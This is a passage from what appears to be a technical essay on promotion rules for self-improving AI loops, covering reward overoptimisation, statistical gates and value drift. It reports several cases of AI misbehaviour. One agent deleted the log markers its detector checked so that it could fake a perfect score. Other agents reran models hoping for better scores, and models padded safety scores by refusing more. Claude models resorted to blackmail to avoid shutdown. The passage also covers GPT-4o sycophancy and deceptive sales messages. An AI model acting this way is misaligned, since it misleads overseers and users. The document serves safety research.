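Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). Stopping at the peak would give the best result, but finding it requires the true score, which the designer usually lacks.

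Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the true score at any given KL distance. The penalty had the same effect as stopping the run earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar amount of optimisation. A single KL limit would therefore be strict for one kind of candidate and loose for another, which is awkward in a loop that tries many kinds of edit.

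The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers. Correcting for answer length, which such training often exploits, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the protection a KL penalty gives depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty allows true utility to rise without limit. If they are more common, so that the error distribution is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the starting model.

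Suppose one answer in a million receives a reward of a million by mistake. A candidate that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 10,000 in average reward, yet its divergence is only 0.08 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a one-in-a-million error would be about five standard deviations, and the same shift would raise the average reward by only 0.05 standard deviations.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails. A benchmark scored out of 100 also limits how large errors can be, but a loop that promotes agents on profit or the number of tasks completed has no such limit.

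Work on correlated proxies offers a better distance for such cases. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), consider a proxy that correlates with the true reward as long as the system behaves like the reference version. They recommend limiting the chi-squared divergence, which in the simplest case is

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

Let r be the correlation, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference version. Then

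true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)

The true reward is the sum of a part that the proxy tracks and a remainder. The first part rises by r times the proxy gain. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and its average can fall by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².

In the examples above, the chi-squared divergence is about 9.8 for the deceptive candidate, 1 for the one that greets everybody and 100 for the one that collects mistaken rewards. It rises sharply when rare behaviour becomes common, so it would have caught both harmful changes. It is much less sensitive to a gradual shift between common behaviours. A candidate that flatters users in 60% of its answers instead of 50% scores only 0.04.

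The amount of KL a designer can safely allow also depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed in a simplified model that M comparisons and a budget of K nats support a gain of at most roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond log(pM) nats, a larger budget brings no further gain and risks optimising the proxy's errors. In experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true judgements and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The predicted form fitted well, with R² between 97% and 99%.

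The budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is a problem for a long loop. The largest dataset in those experiments had 300,000 comparisons, enough for a budget of at most 12.6 nats. If each promotion moved the system one nat further from the original, the budget would last about a dozen rounds. After that, the designer would have to nearly triple the dataset for each additional promotion.

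### Which version to compare with

Measuring distance from the predecessor would let the loop make the same amount of change again each round, but small changes could then add up, as they can under a gate on values.

Suppose a promotion rule allows a candidate to lose up to 2 points of honesty on a scale from 0 to 100. If the rule compares each candidate with the original model, the total loss can never exceed 2 points. If it compares each candidate with its predecessor, 50 promotions can lose 100 points, though only if every promotion loses the full 2. If each promotion instead moves honesty up or down by 2 points at random, the score after 50 promotions is typically about 14 points (2 × √50) from where it started. Selection for capability tends to push a correlated value in one direction, so a real loop that compares with the predecessor may well do worse than the random case.

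The original system is the better reference for values. A system can become far more capable while its honesty stays at 94%, so comparing its values with the original's does not in itself block progress. A limit on KL divergence from the original blocks progress because any new skill changes what the system writes. A distance limit is more useful when measured from the current version, where it can flag unusually large steps. Capability also needs a comparison with the current version, or a less capable system could replace it.

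Using the original as the reference means keeping it in working order, because every new set of test questions needs a score from it.

### What a gate lets through

Comparing with the original does not help if the test misses a drifted candidate. Suppose that 10% of candidates have drifted, and that the gate catches 95% of those and passes every sound one. Out of 1,000 candidates, it passes 900 sound ones and 5 drifted ones. If the loop promotes from these without favouring either kind, the chance of at least one drifted promotion in 50 is

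1 − (1 − 5/905)⁵⁰ ≈ 24%

Getting this below 1% would take a gate that catches about 99.8% of drifted candidates.

Even 24% is optimistic if drift raises the capability score. An agent that deletes inconvenient tests may score higher than an honest one, so it will probably win if it passes the gate. Suppose each round has 20 candidates, two of which have drifted, and a drifted candidate always outscores the sound ones. If each drifted candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% per round. Over 50 rounds, the chance of promoting one is more than 99%. Generating more candidates per round would speed up progress, but it would also make it more likely that a drifted candidate passes.

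A gate on candidates also does nothing to correct a current version that has already drifted. If the candidates it produces inherit the drift, the gate will reject most of them, and the loop will seem to have stopped finding improvements. A designer who sees rejections jump should retest the current version and be ready to restore an earlier one.

### Statistical promotion rules

Some of a gate's mistakes come from noise in the test, and statistical rules can limit those. The simplest gate, called a greedy gate, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current version. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) let agents edit their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds on question-answering and coding benchmarks. Under the greedy gate, about 46% of accepted updates brought no real improvement.

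Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, proposed a much stricter rule. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful with a statistical test, and it limits the chance of making even one mistake over the whole life of the loop. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The system proposes a change, and a quick test screens it.
2. The protocol freezes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule.
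3. It reserves part of a fixed error budget δ. One valid schedule gives attempt k the share αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).
4. It compares the two versions on fresh test items.
5. The candidate takes over only if the evidence is strong enough for αₖ. A failed attempt uses up its share too.

The shares add up to at most δ however long the loop runs. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. So if the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is at most 5%.

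One of the tests works like a series of bets. A balance starts at 1, and each comparison multiplies it by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the current version's and λ is the fraction of the balance that is bet. If the candidate is no better, the balance does not grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. On the first attempt, the balance has to reach 40, which corresponds to α = 0.025.

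In a short training run with an image classifier, the rule accepted one update and rejected the next. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than its parent in the fresh comparison. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but that gain disappeared in the fresh comparison, so the system kept the parent model.

The shrinking shares make later improvements hard to accept. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a modestly better candidate had a 28.7% chance of passing at an error level of 5%, but a 4.6% chance at the stricter level for the tenth attempt. In experiments by Gao, Qi and Cui, one version of this rule accepted no updates and another accepted three across all its runs.

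The paper's own rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad, rather than the chance of making any mistake. Each acceptance makes more of the error budget available for the next test. In the main experiments, the limit was 30%, and an update counted as unacceptable only if it scored at least 10 points below the current version. About 3% of accepted updates brought no improvement. The average final gain was 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for the greedy gate.

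So the greedy gate accepted many useless or harmful updates and still finished only about a point behind. A loop that selects for capability can recover from a capability loss because later rounds reward whatever repairs it, but nothing in the loop rewards repairing a lost value. The experiments measured only task performance, and TRUST's settings would be far too loose for a test of values, because a series of losses just under 10 points could take a score from 100 to nearly zero in about ten promotions.

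A gate on values should limit the chance of any mistake, as the Statistical Gödel Machine does, and put the burden of proof on the candidate. For honesty, a candidate would pass only if the test showed that its honesty rate was less than 2 percentage points below the original's. Suppose both versions are honest 94% of the time. With an error level of 5%, each needs to answer about 1,700 questions for the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing. If the designer divides the 5% equally among 50 tests, each version needs to answer about 4,400 questions per test. That is practical for short questions, but probably not for tasks that take an agent several days.

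A promotion objective that combines these parts would be:

promote the candidate with the highest C, provided that C > C_now and, for every protected value i,

Vᵢ > Vᵢ(A₀) + authorised changeᵢ − marginᵢ, shown at error level α

C is now the capability score itself, and A₀ is the original version. Statistical methods can control only errors due to chance. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, their framework cannot repair a badly specified objective, so a test that measures the wrong thing will keep passing the wrong candidates.

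### Ranking values first or locking them

A designer who wants more protection than a gate provides might rank candidates by values and use capability only to break ties. In the opening example, D would beat C because it scores one point higher on honesty, even though it scores three points lower on capability. Detailed scores are almost never equal, so capability would rarely count. If the honesty test has 4 points of noise, many promotions would go to the candidate with the luckiest score. The rule also keeps rewarding higher honesty scores after honesty is good enough, and value scores can be gamed. Anthropic found that training a model on cases close to a misalignment test improved its score on that test but not its results on held-out audits.

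Treating scores within 2 points of each other as ties lets capability affect the ranking again, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose version X scores 94% on honesty and 0 on capability, Y scores 92.5% and 5, and Z scores 91% and 10. Y beats X and Z beats Y, because each pair ties on honesty and the winner is more capable. But X beats Z, because it scores 3 points higher on honesty. A loop that compares each candidate only with the current version would go from X to Y to Z, and the small losses in honesty would add up as they do under a gate that uses the predecessor as its baseline.

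Another option is to put the value function in a component that the loop may not edit. *Goedel Machines* allows changes to the utility function if they are justified under the old one. This option rules out even those changes, so people outside the loop have to make any corrections.

The lock protects the component's code, but the component still depends on input from the rest of the system. For example, a locked function might reject plans harmful to users, but judge each plan from a summary written by an editable part of the system. A candidate whose summaries leave out side effects can then get harmful plans approved without changing the function. Similarly, the language model that rewrote its own weights could not edit its output layer, but its other edits could still change that layer's output.

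Keeping the evaluation process out of the candidate's control is easier to justify, because a candidate could otherwise pass any gate by rewriting it. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, access to the test data, the acceptance rule and the record of the error budget out of the candidate's reach.

### An objective that improved values

Chen and colleagues used an objective with a gate to improve values, reversing the usual roles. Their automated researchers, the AI agents that developed training methods against ten known failures, earned their score for safety and had to pass a gate on capability. For each safety benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

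closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the total for a failure was the geometric mean over them. This limits how far a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a geometric mean of 0.34, so a method with those shares scores lower than one that achieves 0.4 on all three. A method that brings no improvement on any one of the benchmarks gets a total of zero.

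The gains extended beyond the benchmarks used in the score. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also did better in almost every comparison in an audit where another model invented new scenarios and pressed the system for up to five turns. The same was true on larger models.

Using several benchmarks mattered. When the agents optimised only one test of resistance to instructions hidden in data, their best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test, but −12% and 2% on two related held-out tests.

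The capability gate was loose. It rejected a method only if the method's 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. Each test had 200 or 300 questions, so a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study therefore shows that capability did not collapse, not that it stayed the same. The same gate applied to values would let through substantial drift, and more if the test had fewer questions.

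In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to improve ten safety traits at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02, but a gate on over-refusal rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 21.61. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this gate. Without it, the agents would have made the model look safe in the easiest way, by making it refuse more.

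The winning versions also ended up at the limit, as expected when refusing more raises the score. In a similar run on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner passed the over-refusal gate by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10, well within measurement noise.

The agents sometimes tried to beat the objective by luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent ran the same model again, hoping for a better score. A rule that counts every attempt against an error budget would make this much less rewarding.

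In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a somewhat stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This gives hope that an older version could help keep its successors' values in place. But the study did not follow a chain of promotions, in which each version builds the next, or test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

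### Promotion rules at AI companies

AI companies also need rules for promoting whole models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development and after deployment. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a more definite sequence, with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. These reviews are gates, but they rest partly on judgement rather than a single score.

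For self-improvement, the important step comes when a model starts helping to build its successor, which can happen inside the company well before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes how a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has committed for now to wait 14 days before using such a model for research on making future models more capable.

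The wait requires only that time pass, so a model with bad values can get through it as easily as any other. The wait helps with value drift only if people use the time to test the model and can stop its promotion if the results are bad. Amodei's proposal also includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies, which could provide that check.

Most criticism concerns speed. Gould and Bostock put the proposal into a forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

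The length of the wait matters for values because it limits which tests can finish. Two weeks is plenty of time to ask a few thousand questions about honesty. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably can take many long runs.

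## How a proxy preference changes behaviour unnoticed

A gate protects a value only if its test measures that value. If the test measures a proxy preference instead, a system can keep improving on the proxy while its behaviour moves away from what the designer wanted. This can happen because the proxy omits something the designer wanted, the system interferes with the evidence behind its score, harmless-looking training data changes the model, or competition rewards bad behaviour. All four have happened, one of them in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

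### User approval in ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

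OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the likely cause was a change in what training rewarded. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

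Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user approval.

| Weights (main, approval) | Lost by flattering | Gained by flattering | Better-rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Honest |
| 1.0, 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | Honest |
| 0.8, 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | Honest |
| 0.8, 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Flattering |

Either change alone leaves honesty ahead. A developer who tests the changes separately will approve both and then train a flatterer.

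OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision.

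The trial with users was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model trained to win approval should do well in such a trial even if its answers are no better.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and said it would block a launch over problems such as deception even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, so a bad result would not by itself have stopped a promotion.

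### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear case of cheating in a side experiment. The language model inside its coding agents had a fault that sometimes made it write out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text when its input grew very long. It might report that all the tests had passed without having run any. Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents without this fault.

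Each agent attempted three coding tasks, each worth up to 2 points. It got the first point if its log contained no invented tool use, and could get the second only if it also used real tools throughout. To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

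Two agents stood out over 150 rounds. One averaged 1.67 points and had actually reduced the fault, building on ancestors that kept better records of tool use and filtered out invented calls. The other scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained.

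A rule that promotes the highest scorer would have replaced the better agent with the one that cheated. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and saw more cheating when the functions were visible. But hiding them could not protect the evidence used for scoring, because editable code inside the agent produced it. The scoring rule also counted missing evidence as success, so destroying the evidence was the quickest way to score well.

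### Self-training on harmless data

A loop can also damage a system's values without any fault in the score or the data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how self-improvement affects agents' safety, and called the unintended harmful changes misevolution. Some of the models they tested were trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them. Running the code checks each solution, so the method needs no outside data.

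| Starting model | Mathematics (MATH500) | Safe answers (HarmBench) | Refusals (RedCode-Gen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% to 74.4% | 64.0% to 59.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.2% to 76.2% | 64.8% to 57.0% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 54.0% to 72.6% | 70.5% to 63.5% | 31.3% to 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 54.8% to 78.6% | 66.5% to 60.8% | 32.5% to 5.0% |

HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, so a fall of 5 points in one model could be mostly noise. But all four models became less safe on every safety test they took. On RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code, the smaller coding model refused 50 requests before self-training and 1 afterwards, which is much too large a drop to be noise. None of these models was very safe to begin with, so little may have been keeping their behaviour stable.

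Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that one model had generated and found ordinary coding tasks, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, without the reinforcement learning. Its rate of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play, so the damage required neither harmful data nor self-play. The researchers suspect that the pressure to improve at the task overwrites a shallow layer of safety training. The comparison doesn't isolate that pressure, since both versions trained on the same kind of task, but it does show that filtering out harmful content would not have helped, because there was none to remove.

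Safety fell gradually over 200 steps of training. A short repair with 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers raised one model's safety from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

Other agents changed without any update to their weights. A coding agent built on a much larger Qwen model wrote up strategies from its past work and consulted them on later tasks. The share of 50 software issues it solved rose from 46% to 60%, but the share of malicious code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling it to treat the saved strategies only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

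Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The rating was a proxy for good service, but the agent learned from this one lucky result that it could earn a high rating without good service, and it began to treat refunds as the way to do so. By round 60 its safety had collapsed.

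### Traits hidden in numbers

Some data can carry a preference that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiment, a teacher model told to love cats continued lists of numbers, a filter removed everything except the numbers, and a student model trained on the lists came to prefer cats. The effect appeared when teacher and student were made from the same pretrained base model, but not when their base models differed. In a self-improvement loop, teacher and student often share a base model, because a candidate may learn from text that its predecessor wrote.

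Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in models trained with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The researchers trained students on 10,000 lists from teachers that preferred various animals, then asked each student about its favourite animal using 50 differently worded questions, each asked 100 times.

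Before training, the Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at LoRA rank 32, but in 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. The best rank varied between animals, and a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it didn't appear in Llama 3.1.

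The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The student that reached 50.4% was trained and tested with the same default prompt. When the test had no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to how the model processed the word "Qwen" in the default prompt.

This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for values to spread, which is reassuring for loops that retrain all their weights, but the same fragility can hide a preference during testing. A designer who tested without the prompt would see "wolf" answers rise from 8.9% to 12.9% and might well promote the student, which would then answer "wolf" half the time in ordinary use.

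### Competing for an audience

The rules of Go decided who won AlphaGo Zero's matches, but if an audience decides instead, a candidate may win by misleading it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

The training worked as follows:

1. A model wrote two messages from the same source, such as a product description or a news article.
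2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, said what they thought of the messages and chose one.
3. The model trained on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought.

Another model then checked new messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harms. These are some of the results with text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50%.

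| Task and model | Gain in points | Harm measured | Messages with that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% |
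| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% to 5.53% |

The harms mostly increased, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

In percentage points, every gain in the table is larger than the rise in harm, but in relative terms the rise in harm is larger in most rows. Llama's win rate in sales went from 50% to 55.9%, a relative rise of 12%, while misrepresentation rose by 14%. In elections, its relative gain was 10%, while disinformation rose by 26%. The contrast in sales looks sharper in the paper's summary, which pairs a gain of 6.3% with the 14% rise in deception. Those figures come from different training methods, and the run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deception.

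It is also unclear how much of the deception helped the models win. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its sales barely changed, at +0.08 points. If false claims had been winning customers, sales should have risen too. The 57% rise is also based on few cases, from about 9 to about 15 of 1,024 pitches (0.91% to 1.43%). Some of it may come from chance or from fine-tuning itself, as in the self-training experiments. The election results are stronger evidence that competition was responsible, since both models gained votes and spread more disinformation under both methods.

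The gains with the simulated audience also appeared in a test with real people, where the Llama model trained with text feedback won 520 of 925 comparisons of product descriptions (56.2%) against its original version. A company that promoted models by sales would therefore have reason to choose this one, and would not see the additional false claims in its sales figures.

### When the value test enters the objective

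The obvious remedy is to test for the bad behaviour and train against it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after Claude 4 models had sometimes taken drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in dilemmas that tested for blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

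Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Using model-written examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

Training on these near-copies of the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the original test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such examples. The two models differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the experiments. Training had improved the test score much more than the behaviour it was meant to measure,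 which also made the test less useful for finding the remaining misbehaviour.

Other training did carry over to new situations:

- In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. It matched the best result above with 3 million tokens of text instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did best on the wider audit.
- Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another experiment. Improvements from the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.
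- Adding tools that the model didn't need, and varying the system prompts, made ordinary harmlessness training improve the dilemma scores faster.

The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as without any of this training. They think the data with rewritten advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour.

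For a promotion objective, this suggests training on material unlike the test, so that the test can still show whether the training worked. But the researchers do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating, and a loop that selects for benchmark scores can easily reward it.

### The drift hypothesis

Even a test that never enters training can lose its value if developers use it to select every new version. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined a strong version of this worry, which they call the alignment drift hypothesis. It holds that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests.

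Part of the argument is that there may be many more ways for a model to be misaligned but look aligned than to be aligned. If random changes can move a model from one state to the other without hurting its performance, and a long series of them tends to leave it in the larger group, the model will eventually become misaligned in a way the tests miss. Clymer and his co-authors knew of no experiments that had tested these assumptions, so they used two toy models to see what would follow from them.

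#### Selection among agents

The first model has 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each has its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step, and each is either detectable or undetectable. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect. New aligned agents replace them, and their traits are drawn from the current population.

A simpler version with fixed numbers shows why the test becomes less effective. Suppose every agent has a 10% chance of drifting at each step, and 1% of agents are undetectable. Each round removes a tenth of the detectable agents and none of the undetectable ones, so the ratio of undetectable to detectable agents grows by a factor of 1/0.9. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 44 steps. By then, roughly 30% of the population is misaligned, and the detector can't find any of those misaligned agents. With a 1% chance of drifting, reaching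 the same ratio takes about 457 steps.

In the full model, alignment declines more slowly because agents drift at different rates. Developers catch many of the fast drifters early, which makes the population more stable, and alignment falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If slow drifters are common in the starting population, the decline soon levels off, but if they are rare, undetectable misalignment can spread before that happens.

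#### Training against a detector

The second model is a single system trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss:

loss = −(capability + detector reading − occasional penalty × alignment)

detector reading = min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

Bias stands for anything about the system that makes the detector rate it as more aligned than it is. Noise is a random factor that averages 1. The occasional penalty stands for training data that happens to push the system slightly in the wrong direction.

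Ignoring noise, suppose one of these pushes lowers alignment from 1 to 0.9. The detector reading also falls to 0.9, so training raises it. Because the reading depends on the sum of alignment and bias, training raises each by 0.05, to 0.95 and 0.05. The reading is back at 1, so the correction stops. After ten such pushes and corrections, alignment and bias are both 0.5, and the detector still gives a perfect reading.

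Noise in the detector makes this worse, because an aligned system sometimes gets a low reading and training then increases the bias although nothing was wrong. The outcome improves if fooling the detector carries a penalty. When Clymer and colleagues penalised bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. A real system would face such a penalty if the detector relied on internal features that the system also needed for its work, because distorting them would make it less capable.

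#### Why it is probably false of current agents

The researchers themselves conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training to be harmless or honest, yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. The misaligned behaviour they had seen mostly resembled that of characters in the training text, or something that training had directly rewarded, rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal that a model had reached by chance.

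Their own experiment was inconclusive. When they fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on ordinary instructions, its willingness to break the law to preserve itself or gain power changed little. GPT-4o mini became more willing at first and then less so, which doesn't fit steady drift. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will be either wrong or harmless in practice, since drift may be slow enough for developers to keep improving their tests.

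The misevolution results do not count against this verdict, because they concern a simpler failure. Those models stopped refusing harmful requests, and ordinary safety tests detected the change. The drift hypothesis predicts misalignment that such tests miss, and the self-training experiments did not test for it.

The verdict also applies to agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5's generation. The paper predicts that detection will get harder as models learn to recognise tests, and drift may speed up as agents accumulate longer memories. The toy models therefore give designers of long loops a reason to renew the tests, but not to assume that every loop ends in hidden misalignment.

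### Signs that would have come earlier

ChatGPT's testers could easily have built the missing test by presenting the model with false beliefs and bad plans and counting how often it agreed. A rise in approval without a matching rise in correct answers would also have been a warning sign. OpenAI already knew before the launch that the experts were uneasy, which was a third warning sign.

An agent that really uses tools leaves markers in its log, so the cheating agent's log, which had none, should have scored zero. Researchers can also plant a known fault in the log and check that the detector finds it. The jump to a perfect score after two modifications was a good reason to read the code, where the deletion was easy to see.

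Regular safety tests would have exposed misevolution. Shao and colleagues ran HarmBench every ten steps in some of their runs, and the decline in safety was visible well before the end. Agents with memory need a different testing schedule, because one unusual reward can change their behaviour abruptly. Testing them without their memory would hide the problem. In a related set of service, sales, medical and financial scenarios, none of the models acted unsafely without memory, but several did in more than 60% of cases with it.

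Comparing the student before and after training would have revealed subliminal learning that inspecting the number lists would have missed. The test would need to use the training prompt as well as other prompts. Training a second student on lists from a teacher with no special preference would show which changes came from the first teacher's trait.

A checker could compare every claim in the sales pitches with the product description, as El and Zou's checker did. But false claims are rare, so detecting a rise from 0.91% to 1.43% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 6,700 pitches from each version. A few hundred spot checks would probably miss it.

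For Claude, the sign was that misbehaviour fell sharply on dilemmas like those in training but not in the wider audits. Tests kept out of promotion can reveal the same difference in any loop, provided they are also kept out of training and the designer replaces them once they have influenced a decision.

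## What self-play fixes and what it leaves free

AlphaGo Zero's value function, the result under the rules of Go, stays the same throughout self-play. But a fixed value function determines only part of a system's behaviour, and how much it determines depends on the game.

### Games with a winner and a loser

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or Go, each player gains what the other loses. Every such game has a single value v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against any opponent, and the second player has one that limits any opponent to at most v on average.

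Suppose two training runs both find optimal play, and a designer pairs the first player from one run with the second player from the other. The first player earns at least v and the second concedes at most v, so the result is exactly v. Optimal strategies from different runs are therefore interchangeable.

The value does not settle the moves, though. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four AlphaZero networks that started from different random seeds and trained for a million steps each. These were their preferences for Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez, an old and common opening:

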